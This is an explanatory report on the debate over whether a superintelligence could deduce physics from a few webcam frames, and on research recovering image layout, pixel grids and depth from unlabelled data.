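# What Realistic Images Reveal About the World and the Camera That Made Them

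## The dispute over the falling apple

A camera makes a photograph by gathering light through a lens or a small hole and measuring it with a sensor at a grid of points. The measurements depend on the subject, where the sun or lamps were, how the surfaces curved, how far away they were, and the lens and sensor. People can recover much of this at a glance, but they have a lifetime of experience with seeing. How much could an observer recover if it began with little or no knowledge of the world or of cameras?

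Computer vision researchers have worked on parts of this question for decades. Berthold Horn's textbook *Robot Vision* describes a vision system's job as, in a sense, running the imaging process backwards, from the picture to the scene (the arrangement of objects, surfaces, lights and camera that produced it). Computer vision systems usually start with a lot of built-in knowledge. The extreme form of the question, which assumes no built-in knowledge and as much intelligence as possible, comes from an argument about artificial intelligence.

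### The claim and the reply

The dispute began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, imagined a human civilisation much cleverer than ours that receives pictures from outside its universe, one every ten years, and works out from them the space and physics of the senders' world. The humans stand for an AI, and the slow, rather dim senders stand for its makers. Yudkowsky then claimed that in our own world a "Bayesian superintelligence", a mind far beyond ours that adjusts its beliefs to evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes, would need only a webcam to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. It would have done so "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", and might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

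Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames, because two positions give a speed and a third gives a change of speed. If the apple has dropped 0, 5 and 20 pixels in successive frames, it moved 5 and then 15, and the difference of 10 is its acceleration in pixels per frame squared. In a companion essay of the same month, *Changing the Definition of Science*, Yudkowsky sketched how the machine might continue from there. It notices that distance grows as the square of time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. Because those laws let bodies act on each other across empty space, it looks for a more local theory, arrives at a universal speed limit, and ends by considering that general relativity might be worth testing. Only the square of time comes from the apple, and the later steps come from mathematics and a preference for certain kinds of theory. Three frames cannot establish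 even the square of time, since some quadratic curve passes through any three points, so testing it requires a fourth frame.

Yudkowsky hedged the claim more than its reputation suggests, allowing that Newtonian mechanics might be the dominant hypothesis, with general relativity merely under direct consideration. How much that concedes depends on what "consideration" means. An ideal reasoner that weighs every computable theory has general relativity on its list before it has seen anything, so the frames matter only if they raise the theory's probability enough to act on.

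In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* On the strong reading of the claim that titotal adopts, the machine should rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of possible laws after three frames of the apple, and should give general relativity a decent likelihood after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal set aside a weaker reading, on which the machine just happens to write down the equations while playing with mathematics, because a monkey at a typewriter could do as much. For titotal, the machine must be able to use what it has learnt from the frames.

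titotal then showed readers two pictures, one of an apple and one of a field of grass, and invited them to work out how a superintelligence might get from these to Einstein. The reply grants a surprising amount. It assumes that the machine can decode the image format. It accepts that a first image rules out a vast number of possible worlds, that two frames of a slightly turning apple could suggest a solid object in three dimensions, and that a third could show motion that is not uniform. It denies that any of this leads to a law of gravity, mainly because the pull between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to register. Near the end comes a confession: the apple was a still from a computer-generated video and the grass came from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Neither program contained Newtonian gravity or general relativity. No one could have deduced those laws from the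 pictures, titotal argued, because the laws had played no part in making them.

One commenter objected that titotal's pictures had little background detail, while most images of a falling apple, and most people's mental images of one, have a lot. The commenter also thought titotal had treated the superintelligence too much like a clever human doing a physics exercise, when it would search every bit of its input for clues about the kind of world it was in. According to the commenter, the machine could infer from the input's two-dimensional structure and strong local correlations that its designers, if it has any, probably live in three-dimensional space. It could also infer time from successive images and a light source from shadows, and it could guess the relative sizes of things, including its own input device, from how far the apple moves.

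These items concern background structure, the regularities a picture has beyond its subject, and none of them is a law of physics. The commenter sketched them without working any out, and some require large inferential steps. For example, correlation between neighbouring pixels is good evidence that the numbers belong on a flat grid, but the observer needs something more to infer depth.

A similar list had appeared fifteen years earlier in the comments under *That Alien Message*, where a reader proposed that video of a falling rock could reveal the density of the air, the structure of the camera (from lens flares) and the composition of the light source (from its spectrum). Other readers objected that a camera that stores only red, green and blue doesn't record the spectrum, and that a webcam may be too coarse to show air resistance. One complained that the list assumed an observer who already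 knew about planets, optics and what minerals look like. The reader who proposed the list replied that, in principle, an observer could try every possible body of background knowledge and keep whichever explained the video best, but conceded that nobody has the computing power to do it.

### Three claims in one

The two sides often argue about different things because they don't separate three claims. The most modest is that an observer could infer the layout of the scene and of its own sensor, for example, that something round is in front of something flat, with light from the upper left, seen through a lens that bends straight lines a little. A much stronger claim is that it could infer the laws of physics. The third is that it could know whether the world in the picture is simulated. titotal raised this claim by pointing out that an AI must take seriously any physics a programmer could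 write.

The use of computer graphics weakens the claim about laws, at least for those two pictures, and makes the question of simulation vivid. It hardly affects the claim about layout, because whoever made the apple gave it a shape, a light and a virtual camera. An observer who inferred all three would have been right, whether or not the code included gravity.

The claim about laws also depends on the claim about layout. When a reader asked Yudkowsky for a proof of concept, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (SforSingularity, 2009) offered a program by Schmidt and Lipson at Cornell University that had found conserved quantities, such as energy, in measurements of moving objects. A commenter, SilasBarta, pointed out that the researchers had given the program positions and velocities instead of video, had picked heavy parts and short runs so that air resistance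 did not matter, and had told it to look for quantities that stay constant. Yudkowsky agreed that the work did not support the claim about superintelligence, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Finding a law from video first requires turning pixels into objects with positions, and at Cornell people did that step. This report therefore concentrates on inferring the layout of scene and sensor, which is also where the evidence is best.

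### Basic concepts

A digital picture is a grid of cells called pixels. Each pixel in a colour picture holds three numbers, one for each channel, which measure the light that came through red, green and blue filters. With eight bits per channel, the numbers run from 0 to 255, so a pixel on a red apple might have the values 190, 30 and 40.

Projection maps each point of a three-dimensional scene to a point in a flat picture. In the simplest camera, a dark box with a pinhole, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z lands at x = fX/Z, where f is the distance from the pinhole to the sensor (ignoring that the image is upside down). If f is 5 centimetres, an apple 8 centimetres wide and one metre from the pinhole makes an image 4 millimetres wide.

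A 16-centimetre model apple two metres away can produce the same picture, pixel for pixel, as a smaller real apple closer to the camera. This happens if the model is an exact enlargement and both apples are under the same light and in front of the same plain background. An ambiguity is a set of different scenes, like these two, that produce exactly the same picture. No amount of intelligence can tell from the picture alone which apple it shows, because the picture is identical for both.

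An observer can still prefer one hypothesis. A prior is the probability the observer gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Someone who knows the world might give the ordinary apple 99% and the giant model 1%. Bayesian updating multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The pinhole picture is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 and the observer's preference comes entirely from the prior.

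Suppose the camera has a lens focused at two metres instead of a pinhole, and the picture is sharp. Sharpness is a cue, a measurable feature of a picture that carries information about the scene or the camera. Suppose also that a giant apple at two metres would look sharp 90% of the time, and an ordinary apple at one metre only 1% of the time. Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of a sharp picture gives 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the giant apple and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The probability of a giant apple therefore rises from 1% to about 48%. Although the cue favours the giant apple ninety to one, the two are only about equally likely because the prior favours the ordinary apple ninety-nine to one.

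An observer with no experience of apples needs another source for its priors, and the usual proposal is simplicity, measured by description length. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the data. A row of 100 eight-bit pixels takes 800 bits to list. Suppose the rule "start at 20 and add one each time" takes 60 bits to state and gets five pixels wrong. Each correction needs 7 bits to say which pixel and 8 to give its value, so the total is 60 + 75 = 135 bits, far fewer than the list needs. Solomonoff induction, the ideal that Yudkowsky invokes, turns simplicity into a prior over every computable hypothesis by roughly halving the probability for each extra bit a hypothesis takes to state. No computer can carry it out in full, but it serves as a standard for measuring real observers.

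### How much an image can contain

Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce, and says that one more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses holding a share p of the probability predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. For the observer, a 1 has probability p and would remove the share 1 − p, while a 0 has probability 1 − p and would remove p. The expected loss is therefore 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. This is an average, so a single bit can remove more. If the observer thought a bit had a 1% chance of being 1, a 1 would remove 99% of the probability, but 99 times in 100 the bit would be 0 and remove only 1%.

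A one-megapixel colour image has a million pixels, each with three channels of eight bits, or 24 million bits in total. If every bit halved the number of remaining hypotheses, one such image could pick out a single hypothesis from 2 to the power of 24 million, a number more than seven million digits long. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's way of thinking guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write as code, while the images would take a couple of megabytes. By that estimate, the images contain far more bits than are needed to specify the theory, so the bound alone does not refute the claim about the apple.

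It does not support the claim either, because the raw size of an image is a poor measure of how much information it contains. titotal gave the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, which gives hardly more information than the camera attachment of a Game Boy, a handheld console from 1989. The picture takes up 9.6 billion bits, but "every pixel is black" describes nearly all of them. The rest is sensor noise, which carries information about the camera rather than the room. Repetition also adds size without adding much information. titotal asked what a twenty-first frame would add once twenty had shown an apple falling at constant acceleration.

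Yudkowsky had accepted the principle in 2008, when he wrote that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. He added that a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two have zero correlation across the worlds the observer thinks probable. (Strictly, the two must be statistically independent, since quantities with zero correlation can still depend on each other.) The two writers disagree about how much information is left in a few frames after compression, and what that information is about.

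*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a May 2023 reply by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simple example of missing information. If someone has three siblings, the first male and the second female, even a brilliant mind cannot tell from this whether the third is male or female. The writer also thought titotal had conceded too much about layout, because an observer that does not know how light behaves cannot infer a three-dimensional world from changing patterns on an apple.

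The essay's larger point is that data can determine an answer that nobody can extract. One of its examples is a map, which fixes the shortest route through a few hundred cities, even though checking every route would outlast the universe. But cleverer methods do solve problems of that size exactly, which weakens the example. Cryptography is a stronger example, because a well-encrypted photograph still contains the whole scene, but nobody knows a practical way to recover it without the key.

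## Recovering the layout of a picture from unlabelled numbers

A computer usually stores a picture as one long line of numbers. In the simplest format, the line starts with the red, green and blue values of the top-left pixel, then gives those of the pixel to its right, and continues row by row to the bottom-right corner. Nothing in the line marks the end of a row. An observer that knew nothing about image formats would therefore have to work out how the numbers form a rectangle before it could look for an apple or a shadow in the picture.

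### Finding channels and rows

The main clue is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, because most fall within the same patch of sky, skin or wall. In a 2022 online argument about what a superintelligence could learn from a picture, one participant described how an alien might use this clue. The alien receives 1,572,864 bytes (eight-bit numbers), and each is usually close in value to the byte 3 places earlier and the byte 1,024 triplets earlier.

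Autocorrelation is a way to find such near-repeats. The observer shifts a copy of the stream by some number of bytes, called the lag, and measures how closely it matches the original. A lag of 1 compares red with green, green with blue, and blue with the next pixel's red. A lag of 3 compares each value with the same colour in the next pixel, so the match is stronger. The match weakens at longer lags because the pixels are further apart. But if the rows are 1,024 pixels long, it becomes stronger again at a lag of 3,072, which compares each pixel with the one directly below it.

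The table gives the figures for an invented picture in which the correlation between values of the same colour is 0.97 for adjacent pixels and shrinks by 3% with each further pixel of distance. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.)

| Lag in bytes | Pairs each pixel with | Distance in pixels | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
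| 3 | the next one to the right | 1 | 0.97 |
| 300 | one far to the right | 100 | 0.05 |
| 3,072 | the one below | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3,075 | the one below and to the right | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| 6,144 | the one two rows below | 2 | 0.94 |

The peak at 3 gives the number of channels, and the peak at 3,072 gives a width of 1,024 pixels. Dividing the length of the stream by 3,072 gives a height of 512. A width of 1,023 would be obviously wrong, because each row would start one pixel further out of place than the last, and a vertical door frame would lean at 45 degrees. In a file that lists all the reds, then all the greens, then all the blues, the same picture would have peaks at 1, 1,024 and 524,288.

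Cylab's *Guessing the width of an image* explains that this problem arises when someone finds a picture in a memory dump, or in a raw file that doesn't record its width. In *Detection Of Image Format Using Pixel Interdependency*, El-Sakka and Kamel (1994) found the widths of various images by measuring the entropy per pixel, which is roughly how unpredictable each pixel is. Another suggestion, collected on the programming blog gynvael.coldwind.pl, is to compress the data as a JPEG at many widths. JPEG exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels, so the right width should give the smallest file. This is a practical version of choosing the hypothesis with the shortest description length.

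The observer doesn't have to try the possible formats one at a time. A standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, computes the agreement at every lag together. For this stream it needs something like 32 million steps, which takes a laptop less than a second. A critic in the 2022 argument thought that the number of possible formats made the search hopeless. There are 595,665 ways to divide 64 bits per pixel among five channels, for example, and the critic multiplied such counts by the possible widths and the possible lengths of the header, a block of information at the start of many files. But a header hardly matters, because it shifts the whole picture without changing the lags between pixels.

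The critic also pointed out that a picture and its mirror image score equally well. Flipping a grid left to right or top to bottom, or swapping its rows with its columns, leaves every pixel with the same neighbours. Eight arrangements therefore fit the data equally well, and more pictures of the same kind won't remove this ambiguity.

### The decoding in Yudkowsky's story

The humans in *That Alien Message* apply the same reasoning to single bits, which they receive as stars that brighten or dim once a second. They notice that the first 32 bits and the next 32 differ in only 7 places, whereas two random groups would differ in about 16. Each group of 32 also seems to divide into four groups of 8, because some 8-bit patterns are unusually common, but only when they start at a multiple of 8. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the message begins to roughly repeat. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32,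 each row must have 512 cells, and everyone concludes that the message is a picture made by creatures with four colour channels. The stars stop flickering after 4,194,304 bits, or 256 rows.

The humans don't know how the senders encode numbers in eight bits. They look for the code that makes neighbouring cells most alike, and settle on one with values from −64 to 191. They also find that fewer bits change, on average, between neighbours in a row than between neighbours in a column, which they would not expect from a picture on a symmetrical grid.

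Once they have the right grid, they still have to work out what it shows. After years of work on the first picture, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection from a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit data their inventors have already seen, teachers show gifted students the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224. Both theories pass this test. They can't choose between the theories until the second picture arrives ten years later. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next step of any of the leading automata. Yudkowsky wrote both the message and its solution, so the story illustrates how a decoding might go but isn't evidence that one would succeed.

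### Files that hide the grid

The senders in the story also used an uncompressed picture, and most real files are harder to work with. The critic in the 2022 argument pointed out that JPEG and PNG files don't look like grids of numbers, that video formats store many frames as changes to earlier ones, and that some camera makers encrypt parts of their raw files. Compression is a particular problem for autocorrelation because it removes the redundancy that the method needs, and better compression makes a file look more like random bits.

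The participant who had proposed the alien conceded part of this. It could probably decode compression about as complex as gzip, a common program for shrinking files. A patient mathematician with a computer might work out that the data was a sequence of JPEGs within a million guesses. But decoding a modern video format could be harder than all the other steps combined, and breaking strong encryption would be hopeless at any level of intelligence. Another participant replied that an AI would rarely face this problem, since people who train a network on images give it raw pixel values to make learning easier. That is a fair answer for a sensibly connected webcam, but it means people have done part of the decoding before the observer starts.

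The critic's best example was a megabyte of telemetry, the readings that a machine sends back about itself. It compresses well, so it has structure. But four bytes of it might be a whole number, a decimal or readings from two sensors, and an observer who guessed the format correctly still wouldn't know whether a pressure was in kilopascals or pounds per square inch. Pictures have a similar problem, because an observer can't tell from autocorrelation which channel is red. This doesn't affect the layout, since swapping red and blue leaves every pixel in its place.

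A contest on LessWrong, the forum where the argument had taken place, soon let people try decoding for themselves. The organiser posted an unlabelled file, presented as a possible message from aliens, and gave readers two weeks to describe the process that had generated it, which they did in two days. Commenters noticed patterns that recurred every eight bytes, and one recognised 64-bit floating-point numbers, a standard computer format for storing decimals. Decoded this way, the file was a list of 2,095 numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05.

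Another commenter saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one, and from there found the whole rule. A short program that followed this rule reproduced the file exactly. It started with the first two numbers, x and y. If either was larger than 2, ignoring minus signs, it added x/2 to the end of the list and moved forward one place. Otherwise it added xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moved forward two.

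The contest is decent evidence that people can find an unfamiliar rule in strange data. It is much weaker evidence that they can work out an unfamiliar encoding, because programmers use that number format all the time, and the organiser later regretted choosing it. The file also contained every step of the process, whereas a photograph records only a small part of the scene in front of the camera.

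### Shuffled pixels

Row order helps the observer a lot, because neighbours in the stream are mostly neighbours in the picture. Suppose someone unplugged all the wires between the sensor and the computer and plugged them back in at random. From a single shuffled picture, the observer could learn only how many pixels had each value. But with many pictures shuffled the same way, it can follow each position from one picture to the next. Two positions that are close together on the sensor will tend to be bright or dark in the same pictures.

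This idea goes back to *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007), in which Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues tested a conjecture that specifying the grid from scratch would take a huge number of bits. They turned the correlation ρ between two pixels into a distance, √(−log |ρ|), which is zero for a perfect correlation and grows as the correlation weakens. They ignored the sign of ρ because pixels on opposite sides of an edge can be strongly anticorrelated. An algorithm called Isomap then linked each pixel to its four nearest neighbours, measured longer distances by adding up the links between neighbours, and placed the pixels on a flat map to match those distances. Adding up short links matters because correlation indicates distance reliably only at short range.

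For 27-by-27-pixel pictures of objects against cluttered backgrounds, the typical error in a pixel's recovered position was 9.25 pixels with 10 images, 1.68 with 100 and 1.13 with 2,000. However, the researchers had set Isomap to produce a two-dimensional map, so it did not have to infer the number of dimensions from the images.

In *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, Rahman and Nemenman (2023) also recovered the number of dimensions. They trained on 40,000 artificial black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, made with the "dead leaves" model, which imitates how objects in a scene block each other from view. For each image, a program placed opaque discs of random size at random positions on an empty canvas, covering up to about half of it.

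For every pair of pixels, Rahman and Nemenman then took the average product of their values and subtracted the product of their average values. Suppose that discs cover each of two pixels in 40% of the images. If the pixels were unrelated, discs would cover both in 16% of the images, and the result would be zero. If discs cover both in 30%, the result is 0.14. In the dead-leaves images, the result fell quickly as the distance between pixels increased, and it dropped below zero at about 12 pixels. But it varied a lot between pairs that were equally far apart, so the result for a single pair was not enough to determine the distance between its pixels.

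They converted each correlation C into a distance e^(−C) and passed the full table of distances to t-SNE, a program scientists mostly use to map complicated data. It moves points until those close together in the table are also close together on the map, and gives little weight to points that are far apart. This suits pixels, because only the strong correlations between close neighbours stand out from the noise.

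Unrelated pixels will seem correlated by chance if there are few images. For N pixels with variance σ² and T images, random matrix theory predicts that chance can produce patterns of joint variation as strong as σ²(1 + √(N/T))². With 2,500 pixels, this limit is about 1.6σ² for 40,000 images but about 25σ² for 157 images. Rahman and Nemenman counted the patterns above the limit and used that count to set roughly how many neighbours t-SNE uses for each pixel.

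Each map's score was the correlation between the distances separating every two pixels on the map and their true distances. The correlation was nearly perfect with all the images and still above 0.9 with only 157, using fewer than 30 neighbours per pixel. That is impressively few images, given that no method could recover the exact order from fewer than ten. Specifying one ordering of 2,500 pixels takes about 24,600 bits, and a black-and-white image of that size supplies at most 2,500 bits.

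To find the number of dimensions, Rahman and Nemenman ran t-SNE in one, two, three and four dimensions. Two gave a much better fit than one. In three or four, the fit depended heavily on a setting that controls how tightly the points clump at the start. They therefore chose two, the largest number that gave a good fit whatever the setting. They devised this rule on data whose dimension they already knew, and they warn that t-SNE works poorly in spaces with many dimensions. Still, the program's input did not indicate that the numbers came from flat pictures.

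They also used their map to unscramble natural images from a set of 5,000 landscapes, faces and animals, and the results looked very close to the originals. But they had shuffled these images in the same way as the artificial ones, so a correct map would unscramble them whatever they showed. The earlier experiment by Le Roux and colleagues is better evidence that the map can be worked out from realistic pictures themselves.

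The dead-leaves images have no lighting, lens or camera noise, but an observer can still recover their grid because the discs cover several adjacent pixels. The observer could recover the grid of titotal's computer-generated apple and grass in the same way, so finding a grid doesn't help tell a photograph from a synthetic image.

### Shuffled bits

Efe and Ozakin (2026), in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, used another regularity, which is that moving a picture slightly sideways usually gives an equally plausible picture. Their network tries to learn which operation on the jumbled numbers amounts to a shift of one step. Repeating that shift traces out a row, and a second kind of shift traces out a column. The network learns by minimising the sum of three terms:

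J = J(stationarity) + α J(resolution) + β J(InfoMax)

The weights α and β set the importance of the second and third terms. Stationarity means that a picture's statistics are the same everywhere, so the first term penalises any difference between the statistics of the network's output and those of the same output moved one step. A blurred output could avoid this penalty, so the second term, resolution, penalises information that the output's pixels share, measured as the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. A constant output could avoid both penalties, so the third term, InfoMax, rewards high joint entropy. In tests on artificial waveforms, removing either of the first two terms cut the correlation between the true and recovered signals to about 0.03 or less. Removing InfoMax ruined the result for one type of waveform but improved it for another.

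Efe and Ozakin then shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection for testing image software. The correlation between the original and recovered pictures was 0.995 for pictures 15 pixels square and 0.947 for pictures 27 pixels square. The best older method they tried, which builds on the work of Le Roux and colleagues, reached 0.790 and 0.702. (These figures compare brightness, so they can't be set against Rahman and Nemenman's 0.9, which compares distances.)

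Their hardest test split each pixel into its eight bits and shuffled all the bits together, 1,800 for the small size and 5,832 for the large. The correlations were 0.944 and 0.941 respectively. The network had to work out which bits belonged to the same pixel and which counted most. In ordinary binary, each bit counts twice as much as the next, and the network arrived at a ratio of about 1.36. This result is a rough working version of what Yudkowsky's humans did when they searched for the senders' number code, and it weakens the objection that an observer would have to try every format in turn.

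But digits are much simpler than photographs, because they are plain strokes on an empty background. Efe and Ozakin also cropped them at random positions, which made their statistics the same everywhere (stationary), and set the network to produce exactly two axes. Most of their training sets contained 500,000 pictures, and training on the larger shuffled pictures took 132 hours. They scored each result after choosing the rotation or reflection that matched best, since the method can't determine either. They warn that the network may distort the picture to fit its assumptions if the data are only partly stationary or only partly local (nearby points are the most closely related).

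### Uneven sensors and moving cameras

The statistics of photographs vary slightly with position, since the sky is usually at the top. They vary much more in the signal from an eye, because the retina samples the centre of the view finely and the edges coarsely. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *URLOST*, imitated this sampling with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They grouped measurements that shared a lot of information into 64 clusters, without trying to rebuild a grid, and trained a network to fill in hidden clusters from visible ones.

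A simple classifier that used what the network had learnt put 85.4% of the eye-like images in the right category, and 86.4% of ordinary images with shuffled pixels. SimCLR, a popular method that relies on the grid, scored 90.7% on the intact photographs but only 38.0% on the eye-like images. An observer could therefore learn a good deal about what pictures contain from a rough idea of which measurements belong together, without finding the exact layout.

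If the camera moves, correlations can reveal more than which pixels are neighbours. In *Calibration by Correlation Using Metric Embedding from Nonmetric Similarities*, Censi and Scaramuzza moved a camera around and measured how the brightness of different pixels rose and fell together. They showed that if the motion is random and uniform, the correlation between two pixels depends only on the angle between the directions they point in. An observer can therefore work out where each pixel points relative to the others, even through an unfamiliar lens, but not how far away anything is.

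## Inferring three-dimensional space from a flat picture

An observer that has recovered the grid still has no reason to think that the picture shows a three-dimensional space. A weather map is also a grid whose neighbouring cells resemble each other, and it isn't a view of solid objects. What in a single photograph could lead the observer to infer a third dimension?

### Flat paintings and ray tracers

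In the 2022 argument about decoding, the participant who had proposed the patient alien answered with an argument about description length. Suppose the alien tries two kinds of program to reproduce the grid. One paints flat shapes, such as a blue rectangle above a green rectangle, with a red circle on top of both. The other is a ray tracer, which places shapes, a light and a viewpoint in a three-dimensional space. It draws a line from the viewpoint through each pixel, finds the first shape the line meets, and calculates a colour from that shape and the light reaching it.

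The participant's example had a small sphere that reflects mostly red, a plane below it that emits green, a plane above it that emits blue, and a bright white sphere up and to one side. If a sphere takes seven numbers (three for position, one for size and three for colour) and a horizontal plane takes four, the scene takes 22 numbers, or 352 bits at 16 bits each. That is enough for a crude picture of an apple falling towards a lawn on a sunny day. The ray tracer also darkens the side of the apple facing away from the sun, whereas the flat painting needs an extra rule for shading.

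The mathematics is short too. Put the viewpoint at the origin and let d be the direction of a line of sight, so that td is the point at distance t along it. The line meets a sphere with centre c and radius r where

t² − 2t(d·c) + |c|² − r² = 0

The dot product d·c multiplies the matching coordinates of d and c and adds the results. If the equation has no real solution, the line misses the sphere. Otherwise, for a sphere in front of the viewpoint, the smaller solution is the distance to the visible surface. For a sphere of radius 1/16 whose centre is straight ahead at distance 1, the solutions are 15/16 and 17/16, so the observer sees the point at distance 15/16. The participant pointed to a complete ray tracer in 35 lines of JavaScript, which uses geometry and linear algebra but no information about atoms.

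A ray tracer is still a longer program than a flat painter, so its better predictions must shorten the corrections by more than the extra program length. Suppose the program is 10,000 bits longer and its predictions save 0.1 bit of corrections per pixel. The two total lengths are then equal at 100,000 pixels, because 100,000 × 0.1 = 10,000. Saving 0.1 bit takes only a small improvement in prediction. Halving the typical error saves about one bit per value, since half as many corrections are likely, and by the same reckoning errors only 7% smaller save 0.1 bit. In a one-megapixel picture, the ray tracer saves 100,000 bits of corrections, or 90,000 after subtracting its extra length. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit, the odds in favour of the third dimension are then 2^90,000 to 1.

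This sum leaves out the bits needed to describe the scene. A lawn with 5,000 blades of grass at 100 bits each would take 500,000 bits, five times the gain. One critic thought that any scene detailed enough to match a photograph would probably take more bits to describe than the original PNG file contains. The participant agreed that the whole argument would fail if the critic were right, but did not expect that and noted that someone could test it.

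The critic's standard seems to me too strict a test for depth, because the observer doesn't have to model every blade of grass. It can describe the ground, the apple and the sun in three dimensions and leave the grass to the table of corrections. The argument holds as long as adding some three-dimensional geometry to the best flat description makes the total shorter.

The participant expected the alien to keep adjusting its shapes until no change improved the fit, which should take much longer for the ray tracer than for the painting. Any regular pattern left in the errors would then mean that the model was missing something, such as lens distortion.

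### What depth does to the statistics of pictures

Pictures of natural scenes have a statistical regularity that depth could help to explain. Fourier analysis breaks a picture into waves of brightness, from broad ones that cross the frame once to fine ones a few pixels long. The power spectrum P(k) gives the strength of the waves that repeat k times across the frame. For natural images, as Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese (2012), in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, report, it closely follows a power law:

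P(k) ∝ k^(−α), with α close to 2

Waves twice as fine therefore have about a quarter of the power. But there are more of them, because waves can run in any direction across the picture, and the number between k and 2k grows as k². The two effects cancel, so every doubling of k contributes the same total contrast. Such pictures are scale-invariant, meaning their statistics stay the same under magnification. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, found scale invariance in photographs they took in the woods.

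Objects of a single kind can appear in a wide range of sizes in a picture because they are at different distances. If identical trees stand at random on a flat plain, the number within a distance Z grows as Z², and a tree's height in the picture shrinks as 1/Z. So for every tree at least 100 pixels tall, there are about four at least 50 pixels tall and sixteen at least 25 pixels tall, if none hides another. The number of trees with apparent height close to s is then proportional to s^(−3).

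Ruderman had linked such a range of sizes to the power spectrum with the dead-leaves model of piled-up opaque discs. Give each disc a random brightness b that averages zero. Two points a distance q apart have the same brightness if the last disc to touch either of them covered both. If that disc covered only one, their brightnesses are unrelated. Let P₂(q) be the chance that a new disc covers both points and P₁(q) the chance that it covers exactly one. The correlation is then

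C(q) = ⟨b²⟩ P₂(q) / (P₁(q) + P₂(q))

where ⟨b²⟩ is the average of b². If a new disc has a 1% chance of covering both points and a 3% chance of covering one, the correlation is a quarter of ⟨b²⟩. Ruderman showed that when disc diameters follow s^(−(3+η)), the correlation falls as q^(−η) and the power spectrum as k^(−(2−η)). The trees on the plain correspond to the limiting case η = 0, which gives the observed exponent of 2. The match is only rough, because near trees look larger and hide far ones, whereas in the model a disc's size has nothing to do with its place in the pile.

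Researchers disagreed about whether the power law came from the sizes of objects or from occlusion, the hiding of one object by another. Occlusion creates sharp edges, and the spectrum of an edge also falls as the square of frequency. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* argued for edges because that explanation works for many distributions of size. Later simulations by Hsiao and Millane gave evidence against this explanation. Partly transparent discs still produced a power law if their sizes followed one, and opaque discs with other size distributions could fail to produce one.

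Zylberberg and colleagues then derived the result exactly. When each disc lets through a fraction a of the brightness beneath it, the correlation at large separations is 1 − a times that for opaque discs, but it varies with distance in the same way. For example, discs that are 75% transparent have a quarter of the correlation of opaque ones at each of these separations. If all the discs have the same diameter, the correlation is zero beyond that diameter, however opaque they are.

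This makes the spectrum weak evidence for a third dimension. Mammograms also have power-law spectra, usually with a larger α, even though X-rays pass through tissue and the objects in it don't fully hide each other. A flat collage with the right mixture of sizes would have a power-law spectrum too. An observer that measures an exponent near 2 learns that the things in its picture vary enormously in size, but differences in distance are only one possible reason.

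Edges are more useful for inferring depth. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) points out that the dead-leaves model reproduces the boundaries between fairly uniform regions that appear everywhere in natural images. Where a near object hides part of a far one, the far object's outline ends at the near object's outline and forms a T. An observer can describe this more compactly by ordering whole shapes from front to back than by listing the odd-shaped pieces that remain visible. But this ordering doesn't give the distances between objects, and paper cut-outs on a desk produce the same junctions. To favor a fully three-dimensional scene over flat layers, the observer needs sizes, shading and shadows that all fit the same geometry.

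### Objections to the argument

The critic in the 2022 argument asked how ray tracers had got into the discussion. Someone who already knows that photographs show a three-dimensional world will naturally propose a projection, but the alien was supposed to start without that knowledge. Another commenter estimated how long it would take to find a ray tracer by testing every possible program. A very compact ray tracer takes 64 bytes. If every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, together they would test all programs of up to about 44.6 bytes. Each extra byte multiplies the number of programs by 256, so reaching 64 bytes would take more than 10^46 times as long. The commenter said that people managed to write ray tracers because they had first learnt physics, from far more evidence than one picture.

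These figures rule out a blind search, but the participant imagined the alien listing perhaps a million things that a two-dimensional grid could represent, such as a slice through a solid or the distances to surfaces along parallel lines, and then improving a model of each. Another commenter added that an observer with a concept of two-dimensional space needs far fewer than 64 bytes to reach a projection from three dimensions. That is a reasonable reply, but it gives the observer a substantial prior. The observer knows nothing about our world, but it starts with a stock of mathematical ideas and a sense of which are worth trying.

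A lookup table that lists the pixels could also explain a picture. As a commenter on titotal's essay observed, the law of the universe could simply be that these pixels appear in this order. Such a table fits perfectly, so no picture can refute it, but it takes 24 million bits to list a one-megapixel colour picture and predicts nothing about the next one. A compressed table is a stronger alternative. If an ordinary compressor halves the file to 12 million bits, the three-dimensional description has to take fewer than 12 million, and being shorter than the raw list is little evidence for it.

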